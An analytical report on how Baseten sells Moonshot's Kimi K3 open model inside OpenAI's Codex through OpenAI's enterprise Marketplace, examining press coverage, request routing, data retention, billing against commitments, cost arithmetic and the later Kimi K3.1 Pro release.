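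It is unclear how the Marketplace combines with cloud commitments. Since November, companies have been able to buy ChatGPT Enterprise through Amazon, and OpenAI promises them the same features as direct customers. If OpenAI treats such a purchase as an OpenAI commitment, the buyer could perhaps spend part of it on K3, though OpenAI may well exclude this. If it is allowed, money promised to Amazon would go to OpenAI and then to Baseten, which might use it to rent GPUs from Amazon.

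### What Baseten and OpenAI announced

The earliest account is Philip Kiely's post, which 新浪财经 and 华尔街见闻 both carried in Chinese. Kiely wrote that enterprise teams could now use open models such as GLM-5.3 Flash and Kimi K3 "natively" in Codex and count the spending toward their OpenAI commitments. The two outlets printed the same text, including the approving comment from Tibo Sottiaux of OpenAI, so they count as one source.

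Baseten announced a partnership with OpenAI in a company statement, which the technology site IT Home summarised that evening in an article on 凤凰网. Baseten said that customers could reach K3 and GLM 5.3 through Codex or the Responses API. It promised to run all the models it offers on servers in the United States, with zero data retention for every prompt. It also presented the offer as a way to get more AI from the same budget.

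IT Home's summary is also the main evidence that K3 is part of the OpenAI Marketplace. It describes Baseten as one of the first open-model inference providers in OpenAI's "B2B 市场". The word 市场 can mean a marketplace or a market in general, so the phrase could refer to OpenAI's business customers. The marketplace reading is much more likely, because OpenAI had just launched a catalogue that customers could pay for from their spending commitments, and Baseten's offer worked the same way.

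The only OpenAI comment on the arrangement in these reports is from Sottiaux, who praises openness. None of the reports quotes Moonshot. Openness was also a theme of the conference, but OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) uses the phrase "open ecosystem" for letting developers launch their products inside ChatGPT, not for running a competitor's model in Codex.

#### How one announcement became many reports

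Twelve minutes before IT Home's article, 新浪网 published a short item from the financial outlet Caiwen, which reported that K3 charges counted directly toward a customer's existing OpenAI commitment, with no new supplier purchasing process. Caiwen's next sentence, which began "this means", described K3 as the first Chinese open model to enter the main payment channel for OpenAI's enterprise customers. That wording suggests the claim was the reporter's conclusion and not something Baseten had announced.

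Two more sites published nearly the same sentences the next morning. The technology site Kuai Keji, writing on ifeng (凤凰网), attributed them to unnamed media reports, and the news site Huanqiu attributed them to the financial news agency Cailianshe. TechNode reported the story in English, relying on Sina Finance. All this coverage appears to be based on Kiely's post and Baseten's statement, so the number of articles adds little to the evidence.

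The claims also changed slightly as they spread. Caiwen wrote that customers needed no new purchasing process, but TechNode's English version said "without adding a separate supplier contract". A customer could skip the purchasing process and still have to accept Baseten's terms. A legal department would want to know whether those terms apply, because they would normally determine what Baseten owes the customer if it mishandles a prompt.

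Kuai Keji added that Chinese models had moved beyond benchmark tests in their own ecosystems and into commercial use in the world's main development tools. Baseten had announced only that K3 was for sale this way, not how much companies were using it.

### The route of a request and a payment

The table follows one K3 request, and the money for it, through the companies involved. "Documented" means that Baseten announced it.

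| Step | Company | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Provides the tool that sends the prompt | OpenAI (Codex) | Documented |
| Receives the prompt first | Baseten or OpenAI | Unknown |
| Runs K3 in the United States | Baseten | Documented |
| Counts the tokens for billing | Probably Baseten | Unknown |
| Counts the charge toward the commitment | OpenAI | Documented |
| Bills the customer | Probably OpenAI | Unknown |
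| Pays Baseten | Probably OpenAI, perhaps after taking a fee | Unknown |
| Pays Moonshot | Baseten, if their agreement requires it | Unknown |

#### Whether prompts pass through OpenAI

Codex could send the request straight to Baseten. Baseten's documentation now lists the Responses format, the only one Codex accepts, as supported. But Baseten still tells people using Codex from the command line to connect through Baseten Switch, as developers have done since July. The Marketplace purchase might therefore change only how the customer pays, as with Moonshot's own product on AWS Marketplace.

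Alternatively, OpenAI could receive the request and forward it to Baseten. Kiely's word "natively" suggests that K3 works in Codex without an extra program such as Switch, and IT Home mentions the Responses API, which is the name of OpenAI's own service. Both details support this possibility but don't confirm it. Kiely might also use "natively" for a direct connection to Baseten, which a developer can set up in Codex's settings file, and people often use "Responses API" for any service that accepts the format.

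If OpenAI forwards the requests, two American companies handle the customer's code instead of one. Baseten's promise of zero data retention would cover only Baseten. The customer's contract with OpenAI would determine what OpenAI kept, so a security department would need to review both companies' terms. But OpenAI might be able to supply features, such as web search, that Codex otherwise loses with an outside model.

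A company can partly check this by looking at which internet addresses Codex contacts during a K3 session and how much data it sends to each. A connection to OpenAI is weak evidence by itself, because Codex may need one to log the user in. The average prompt in Dubach's trial of K3 was 119,000 tokens, or roughly half a megabyte of text before any compression. If Codex sends that much to OpenAI at every step and very little to Baseten, OpenAI is almost certainly forwarding the prompts.

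The check doesn't work for tasks that run in the cloud. 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI also announced at DevDay that Codex tasks could move between phone, browser and desktop and continue after the user closes the laptop. If a task runs on OpenAI's machines, OpenAI holds the code while Codex works on it, whichever model answers the prompts. None of the reports on the K3 offer explains whether customers can use K3 for these tasks. A company that wants to keep K3 work off OpenAI's servers is probably better off starting with the version of Codex that runs on the developer's own computer.

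#### US servers and zero data retention

Baseten promises US servers for all the models it offers, so customers don't have to check each one. But a German manufacturer that is glad its code does not go to China may still object to it having to leave Europe. Baseten spreads K3 over several regions, but under this promise all of them would have to be in the United States.

Zero data retention is less straightforward for a coding agent than for a single question, because Baseten has to keep a cache in memory between requests, and the cache holds results that K3 computed from the customer's prompts. This is compatible with a promise not to store the prompts themselves, particularly if Baseten deletes the results soon after the session. A careful customer would still ask how long Baseten keeps the results.

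The promise also doesn't cover the developer's own computer. Codex needs a local record of a session to resume it later, and that record can include the contents of files and the output of commands. The record might help an investigator looking into a suspected leak, but it might also expose that information to someone who steals the laptop.

#### Counting tokens and paying for them

Suppose a company has $1.5 million left in its OpenAI commitment and uses $10,000 worth of K3 in October. Caiwen's phrase "counts directly" suggests that OpenAI would reduce the remaining commitment by the full $10,000, to $1.49 million. This is the natural reading, but it is unconfirmed because the reports don't give a conversion rate.

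Whether the company then receives a bill depends on its contract. If it paid OpenAI at the start of the year, K3 only changes what it gets for that money. If it pays as it goes, OpenAI is most likely to send the invoice, because the arrangement is meant to save customers from dealing with another supplier. On Google's marketplace, purchases from different sellers appear on a single invoice, according to Haranas.

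OpenAI probably collects the customer's payment and passes most or all of it to Baseten. It could keep a percentage, a fixed fee or nothing. Baseten could instead invoice the customer itself and report the amount to OpenAI, but that would be an odd deal for OpenAI, which would be reducing what the customer owed it because the customer had paid Baseten.

The token count determines the charge. Baseten's servers process every token and report the usage in their replies, so Baseten can always supply a count. OpenAI has to trust that count if prompts go straight to Baseten, but if OpenAI forwards the prompts, it can count the tokens itself and compare.

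Failed requests could also cause disagreements. Baseten warns in its documentation that a reply can fail after it starts arriving, without the usual error code, and recommends a limited number of retries. Each retry sends the whole prompt again. With a 119,000-token history, three attempts use 357,000 input tokens to get one useful answer, although the cache should make the later attempts cheaper. A customer would reasonably want to know whether all three attempts count against its commitment.

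The reports also leave open whether Moonshot gets any of this money.

### Who can use it and for which models

The offer is for enterprise customers, and OpenAI decides which of them are eligible. Shipper and DevRev both refer to "eligible" Marketplace customers in general, without giving the criteria. OpenAI could require a minimum commitment, a certain type of contract or a location in certain countries. A company with a small ChatGPT contract may not qualify.

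At DevDay, OpenAI also launched a way for individual Plus and Pro subscribers to use their ChatGPT allowance in other companies' products. Shipper counted about 15 partners and 凤凰网 counted 16. Shipper treats this option as separate from the Marketplace, so a freelancer with a Pro subscription can't assume it covers K3 and may still need an account with Baseten or another host.

Eligible companies can spend only part of their commitment in the Marketplace, according to Shipper, and the size of that part is not public. If OpenAI set the limit at 10%, a company with a $5 million commitment could spend $500,000 on all Marketplace products combined, leaving less than that for K3 if it had already bought DevRev's software the same way. If the company had $1.5 million of its commitment left late in the year, it would still have to spend at least $1 million on OpenAI's own products or risk losing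 that money.

The limit also affects whether a company could make K3 its main coding model. A team that reached the limit in August could lose access until the next contract year, or have to find another way to pay Baseten, which would bring back the purchasing process the arrangement was supposed to avoid.

Every account of the offer includes K3, but the accounts differ on the GLM model. Kiely named GLM-5.3 Flash, while IT Home's summary of Baseten's statement lists GLM 5.3. IT Home may have shortened the name, or Baseten may offer both. Kiely and IT Home both gave the models as examples, so either list may be incomplete.

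This matters to a company's security department because Anthropic's warning about hacking ability was about GLM-5.3, so an approval for the Flash version should not automatically cover GLM-5.3. Developers also need the exact model name for Codex's settings, so a customer should be able to settle the question by checking which names its account accepts.

### The claim that K3 was the first

Chinese nouns usually have the same form in singular and plural, which seems to have caused some of the confusion about the "first" claim. IT Home wrote that "中国开源模型" had entered OpenAI's enterprise purchasing system for the first time. The phrase can mean "a Chinese open-source model" or "Chinese open-source models". The plural makes more sense because IT Home had just named both K3 and GLM 5.3, so the claim covers both models.

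TechNode's English article used the singular and covered K3 without mentioning GLM. A reader would naturally conclude that K3 had arrived first and alone, although Kiely had announced the two together.

Some headlines left out "open" and called K3 the first Chinese large model in OpenAI's enterprise billing. Runway's offer casts doubt on that broader claim. gen-ai.news lists Seedance 2.5, a video model from the Chinese company ByteDance, among the models in the Marketplace launch, in an item dated about seven hours before the first Chinese reports of Kiely's post. This doesn't prove that customers could buy Seedance before K3, because both offers may have opened together, but it makes it hard to call K3 the only Chinese model there on the first day. If Seedance 2.5 is closed, as earlier versions were, the narrower claim about open models is unaffected.

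The narrower claim is believable but not very impressive, because the OpenAI Marketplace did not exist before 29 September and any Chinese open model available at launch would have been among the first. Some of the other partners could be running Chinese open models inside their own software without advertising it. K3 and at least one version of GLM-5.3 were probably the first Chinese open models that customers could choose by name and pay for from an OpenAI commitment.

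## October to December 2026: prices, motives and a newer Kimi model

The reports on Baseten's Codex offer do not give a price for K3. Baseten charges by the million tokens, most likely $3 for input and $15 for output, the rates most hosts charged in July. Cached input costs $0.30 per million tokens at Moonshot's rates.

### The price of one coding task

Suppose K3 reads 2 million tokens and writes 60,000 while fixing a bug. Without a discount for repeated input, the input costs $6.00 and the output $0.90, for a total of $6.90. The table applies other prices to the same token counts.

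| Model and service | Price dates from | Input, per million | Output, per million | Example task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, standard price | July 2026 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $6.90 |
| Kimi K3 at Doubleword, delayed | August 2026 | $2.15 | $11.25 | $4.98 |
| Kimi K3 at Doubleword, overnight | August 2026 | $1.50 | $7.50 | $3.45 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro at Moonshot | October 2026 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $4.60 |
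| Kimi K3.1 Pro Highspeed at Moonshot | October 2026 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $9.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $9.20 |

The Opus prices follow from Franzen's statement that K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Opus 5.5 for both input and output.

Doubleword's cheaper rates are of little use in Codex. Its overnight service can take up to 24 hours to answer, and a coding agent needs each answer before it can take the next step, so a task with 50 steps could take 50 days. The overnight rate suits work that needs only one request per item, such as writing a short description of each of 10,000 files.

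Caching changes the comparison a lot. If 95% of the input comes from the cache, about the share in Dubach's trial of K3, the example task costs $1.77: $0.30 for 100,000 new input tokens, $0.57 for 1.9 million cached tokens and $0.90 for the output. Output is about half of the bill but only 3% of the tokens. The same task would cost $1.18 on K3.1 Pro.

Dubach's whole session cost $7.18, and would have cost about $42 without the discount. He calculated that the same traffic would have cost $11.96 on Claude Opus 4.8 and $23.92 on Claude Fable 5, but he did not run the work on either model, and they might have needed more or fewer tokens.

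For GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the rates in the customer's contract matter most, because a company that commits millions of dollars can often negotiate a discount. That discount may not apply to K3. Without caching, an OpenAI model costs less than K3 on the example task if twice its input price plus 0.06 times its output price is below $6.90. With caching, the output price matters much more. For example, a model that charges $2 for input, $0.20 for cached input and $25 for output would cost $1.40 less than K3 on the example task without caching, but $0.31 more with it. A company that compares only input prices could therefore pick the more expensive model.

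### The price of a finished task

Some requests fail and Codex has to send them again. Ten resends averaging 100,000 tokens each would add a million input tokens to the example task. Those tokens would cost $3.00 at the full input price, or $0.30 if they were all still cached. Longer reasoning also raises the cost. If K3 wrote 120,000 tokens instead of 60,000, the output would cost $1.80.

Failed tasks usually make a bigger difference. If a model succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts and the developer repeats the failed ones until they succeed, a finished task takes 1/*p* attempts on average. At $6.90 per attempt, K3 would cost $7.67 per finished task at a 90% success rate and $11.50 at 60%. These estimates are optimistic because a model that fails a task once is more likely than average to fail it again.

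The developer's time can cost more than the tokens. If a developer costs $100 an hour and takes 15 minutes to discover that an attempt has failed, each failure adds $25. With a 60% success rate, K3's cost per finished task then rises from $11.50 to about $28. A model that cost twice as much per attempt but succeeded 90% of the time would cost about $18 per finished task.

The benchmark results for K3 and Astra give a rough idea of where K3 could be worth buying. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, K3 scored 12.6% and Astra 59%, so K3 would have to cost about a fifth as much per attempt to match Astra's cost per finished task, before counting anyone's time. On the software repairs in DeepSWE, the two models scored almost the same, so nearly any saving per attempt would also lower the cost per finished repair. A company's own repairs may be easier or harder than the ones in DeepSWE.

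### When K3 costs almost nothing extra

For a company that has already committed money to OpenAI, the added cost of K3 also depends on whether it would otherwise lose that money. Suppose a customer has committed $1 million for the year but expects to use only $800,000. Under its contract, the remaining $200,000 lapses at the end of the year. If it spends $150,000 of the $200,000 on K3, it still pays $1 million in total, so K3 adds nothing to its costs except staff time. At $6.90 each, $150,000 buys about 21,700 attempts at the example task.

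Small changes to the assumptions remove much of this benefit.

| Situation | OpenAI products | K3 | Total paid | Extra cost of K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 would lapse | $800,000 | $150,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| The forecast was $100,000 too low | $900,000 | $150,000 | $1,050,000 | $50,000 |
| The company would use everything anyway | $1,000,000 | $150,000 | $1,150,000 | $150,000 |
| Only $100,000 may go to outside products | $800,000 | $150,000 | $1,050,000 | $50,000 |

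In the third row, the company could avoid the extra bill by doing $150,000 less work with OpenAI's models. K3 still wouldn't be free, because the company would be giving up that work instead of paying cash, but this might be a good trade if K3 can do the same work for less.

The last row assumes a 10% cap on Marketplace spending because the actual cap is not public. The company pays for the first $100,000 of K3 from its commitment and buys the other $50,000 directly from a host, while $100,000 of the commitment lapses. The company could stop at $100,000 of K3 and pay nothing beyond its commitment.

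A company that expects money to lapse has a reason to wait until late in the year to spend it on K3, when it can forecast the unused amount more reliably. But if it waits until December, it may not find enough useful work for K3 in time. If the contract lets unused money carry over, spending it on K3 isn't free, because it leaves the company less to spend on other things next year.

Using K3 *in place of* an OpenAI model doesn't save this company money right away. Suppose it moves $100,000 worth of work to K3, which does it for $60,000. The company now uses $760,000 of its commitment instead of $800,000, so $240,000 lapses instead of $200,000, and it still pays $1 million. It saves money only at renewal, when it can commit to less.

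### What each party gains

#### The customer

Gordon (2026) wrote in Fortune on the day K3 launched that businesses around the world were increasingly questioning the cost of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Price is therefore an obvious motive, and the 新浪网 report adds the convenience of skipping the purchasing process. No customer in these reports has explained why it wanted K3 in Codex, so both motives are inferences about buyers in general.

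Another likely reason is bargaining power. A company that has run K3 on its own code for six months knows which tasks it can move to K3 and can use this to ask OpenAI for a lower price at renewal. It also has a second model available if OpenAI withdraws one it relies on.

#### Baseten

Baseten's stated reason, in the announcement that 凤凰网 carried, is that customers get more AI for the same budget. This is a sales argument, and Baseten presumably also wants the business for itself, since the Marketplace gives it access to budgets that companies have already committed and more customers keep its rented GPUs busy.

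Baseten does not depend on K3. In August, it advertised a new DeepSeek model at the top of its K3 page as similarly intelligent and much cheaper. If customers lose interest in K3, Baseten can sell them another model through the same channel.

#### Moonshot

Moonshot has given no reason in any of the coverage of the Codex offer. In July, Scientific American suggested that Moonshot might release a leading model's weights so that other companies can spread K3 far beyond Moonshot's own computing capacity, which helps Moonshot compete with US developers that keep their weights private. Moonshot did not answer the magazine's request for comment.

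This explanation is convincing because Moonshot is short of computing power and doesn't have to process the requests that Baseten handles. *Kimi半年三次道歉* (2026), an article in the business magazine China Entrepreneur (中国企业家杂志), cites a Bloomberg report that Moonshot has access to about 20,000 Nvidia chips through Alibaba and is looking for more.

Moonshot may also be thinking of investors. According to foreign reports cited in the same article, it has filed confidentially to list in Hong Kong, possibly in the first quarter of 2027, after a funding round that valued it at about $50 billion before the new investment. A place in OpenAI's billing system would look good in a prospectus even if it brought in little revenue. This motive is speculation, but it would explain why the "first Chinese model" angle was so useful to Moonshot.

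#### OpenAI

OpenAI's only stated reason is Tibo Sottiaux's comment about openness, which 华尔街见闻 reported. Neither that comment nor a July post by his colleague Dean Ball explains the business decision. Ball was far less enthusiastic than Sottiaux, writing that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", according to Scientific American.

The immediate finances look poor for OpenAI. In the first row of the table above, it would have received the customer's last $200,000 without running a model in return. If the customer instead spends $150,000 on K3 and OpenAI keeps a fee of, say, 10%, OpenAI passes $135,000 to Baseten. If the customer would have used up its commitment anyway, K3 replaces sales of OpenAI's own models, although OpenAI avoids the cost of running them.

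K3 is also a longer-term risk to OpenAI's prices. Fortune (2026) reported that the analyst Patrick Moorhead called the excitement about K3 an overreaction but still thought the model posed a revenue challenge to OpenAI and Anthropic. Dubach explains that a cheaper model can weaken the price of the best one if it is close in quality and works in software that people already use. OpenAI now lets customers compare K3 with its own models inside its coding tool, and pay for K3 from the same budget.

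But the customer stays in Codex. OpenAI keeps the contract, developers keep using its tool every day, and when it releases a better model, they can switch back by changing a setting. Dubach himself suspects that the lasting product may be the workflow around the models, the software that chooses a model, gives it the right information and checks its work. If he is right, it makes sense for OpenAI to give up some model sales to protect Codex's position. If the customer would otherwise move $400,000 a year of coding work to a rival's tool, for example, it would be worth paying Baseten $135,000 to prevent that.

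The second argument seems stronger, mainly because OpenAI could not have kept K3 from its customers by refusing to bill for it. Customers could already run K3 in Codex through Baseten Switch, or in Claude Code as Dubach did. The new payment option makes K3 easier to buy, which probably puts some downward pressure on OpenAI's prices, but most of that pressure already existed. The argument is weaker for customers whose purchasing departments would never have approved Baseten as a supplier, because OpenAI has removed their main obstacle to using a competitor.

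### October 2026: Kimi K3.1 Pro

Less than four weeks after the Codex announcement, K3.1 Pro overtook K3 as Moonshot AI's best model. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents it as the company's most capable open-weight model, with large advances in coding, 3D modelling and financial research. According to China Entrepreneur, Moonshot used much more computing power for reinforcement learning than it had for K3 and extended the training to hundreds of kinds of work.

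Artificial Analysis tested both models. Franzen reports these results, among others:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work in a terminal) | 13% | 67% |
| AutomationBench-AA (business workflows) | 58% | 73% |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA (software security) | 58% | 95% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 59% | 61% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 47% | 52% |
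| Intelligence Index (combined score) | 44 | 55 |

K3's score of 44 is on the revised index, so it isn't comparable with its July score of 57. K3.1 Pro came fourth overall, ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

K3.1 Pro improved most on tests where the model has to take many steps, check the result and try again. Codex does this kind of work, and K3 had been furthest behind Astra on it. K3.1 Pro improved only a little on questions that depend more on knowledge or a single chain of reasoning.

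Moonshot's own results are similar on the terminal test, with 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for Astra. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long coding jobs, K3.1 Pro led with 51.7, against 46.3 for Opus and 42.5 for Astra. But it scored only 38.1 on Terminal-Bench Science, which covers scientific computing, against Astra's 68.1. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for developers, reports another large gap on ProgramBench, with K3.1 Pro at 31.5 and the commercial model in the comparison at 65.0. K3 had scored 77.8 on a test of that name in July, so the two results almost certainly use different versions or scoring rules.

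#### Hacking ability

According to the Korean post, Moonshot's decision to remove hacking-related training data lowered the model's score on Moonshot's own test of writing exploits. A version trained before the removal scored 90.5%, compared with 81.0% afterwards.

So the cut was fairly modest, and it was relative to what K3.1 Pro could have been, not to K3. K3.1 Pro scores 37 points higher than K3 on the security test in the table above. If Artificial Analysis tested the version that Moonshot later released, a security department worried about K3's hacking ability has more reason to worry about K3.1 Pro.

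#### A lower price and a higher bill

K3.1 Pro costs a third less per token than K3, and its cached input costs $0.20 per million tokens. In China, Moonshot cut the input price from 20 yuan to 13 and the output price from 100 yuan to 68, according to *技术至上的kimi，遇到了全球化难题* (田渝, 2026).

K3.1 Pro's lower price saves money only if a task uses less than one and a half times as many tokens as it would on K3. One developer told China Entrepreneur that the same task took about 1.44 million tokens with K3.1 Pro and 610,000 with K3, a ratio of 2.4. At that ratio, the example task would cost $10.86 on K3.1 Pro, compared with $6.90 on K3. This is one developer's test of one task, but the magazine gives a range of 1.6 to 2.4 times, and K3.1 Pro would cost more than K3 even at the low end.

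A higher success rate could easily make up for this on hard tasks. If the Terminal-Bench scores are a fair guide to such work, K3.1 Pro would cost about $16 per finished task and K3 about $53. K3 would be cheaper for simple repairs that both models can do.

People with Moonshot subscriptions noticed the heavier use first, because it used up their fixed allowances faster. One subscriber asked K3.1 Pro to review the structure of a project. The model started five subagents and used up five hours' allowance in little more than ten minutes. 田渝 mentions a developer who typed only "hello" and saw the counter reach 42,000 tokens.

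On 26 October Moonshot apologised for what it called unnecessary use of allowances and said it should have fixed the problem sooner. It gave subscribers back 25% of their monthly allowance, about a week's worth (刘峰, 2026, *Kimi突然道歉，给出大额补偿*). It also changed its settings to reduce needless subagents and shorten the model's output. This was the company's third apology over limits or allowances in about six months.

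Some users China Entrepreneur interviewed blamed the shortage of computing power. Others thought K3.1 Pro suits long tasks but works badly as an everyday tool with a fixed allowance. An independent developer who gave it a long task was pleased. She asked for a complete desktop program in an ornate visual style, and K3.1 Pro worked for about six hours, found its own images and fixed three installation problems without help. The task used 14% of her weekly allowance.

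A company that ran K3.1 Pro through an American host would pay by the token, so it would see the problem on its bill rather than in an allowance. Moonshot's new settings apply to its own service and would not change how the published weights behave on another company's servers, where the number of subagents also depends on the harness.

#### The weights

Moonshot had promised the K3.1 Pro weights for 4 November. They were on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Baseten and other hosts could then run the model themselves, subject to its licence.

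#### The paid-influencer allegations

On the weekend of the launch, an X user named Elshayib alleged that Moonshot was paying influencers outside China to promote Kimi and asking them not to label the posts as paid. Franzen put the allegation in his headline. China Entrepreneur reported on 30 October that Moonshot had not responded, and none of the later coverage contains a reply.

The allegation comes from one person's posts, and neither article confirms the payments. If it is true, enthusiastic posts about Kimi on X, which made up a good part of the excitement about K3 in July, would deserve less weight. The payments would not affect the scores from Artificial Analysis or the British and American government tests. Companies that chose K3 after trying it on their own code would have little reason to reconsider.

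### Use of Kimi models in Codex

None of the coverage of K3.1 Pro reports that Baseten or OpenAI added it to the Codex offer. China Entrepreneur's article of 30 October mentions the offer and names only K3, but it was published before the weights of K3.1 Pro were released. Baseten has a commercial reason to add K3.1 Pro, since customers who want a Kimi model for difficult coding will probably prefer the newer one.

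These reports also contain no figures on how much companies use K3 through the offer. Baseten, OpenAI and Moonshot could each count something useful, such as customers, tokens or the money that customers charged to their commitments.

Moonshot's revenue is a poor substitute. China Entrepreneur cites reports that its annualised revenue rose from about $100 million in March to more than $1 billion in August, with an internal target of $2 billion by the end of the year. That rise came before the Codex offer. Later growth could come from subscriptions, Moonshot's own API or Amazon. Baseten's payments to Moonshot, if there are any, might be too small to notice.

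Cheaper open-weight models may also have taken some of the demand. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash on 17 October at an off-peak input price of about 1 yuan per million tokens, a thirteenth of K3.1 Pro's. A week later, developers were using it to process 33.6 trillion tokens a week, more than any other model in the worldwide ranking that China Entrepreneur cites. One entrepreneur told the magazine that users accept only a premium price for the very best model or the lowest price available. K3 in Codex is neither the best model nor the cheapest, so its appeal may depend more than usual on money that customers have already committed.
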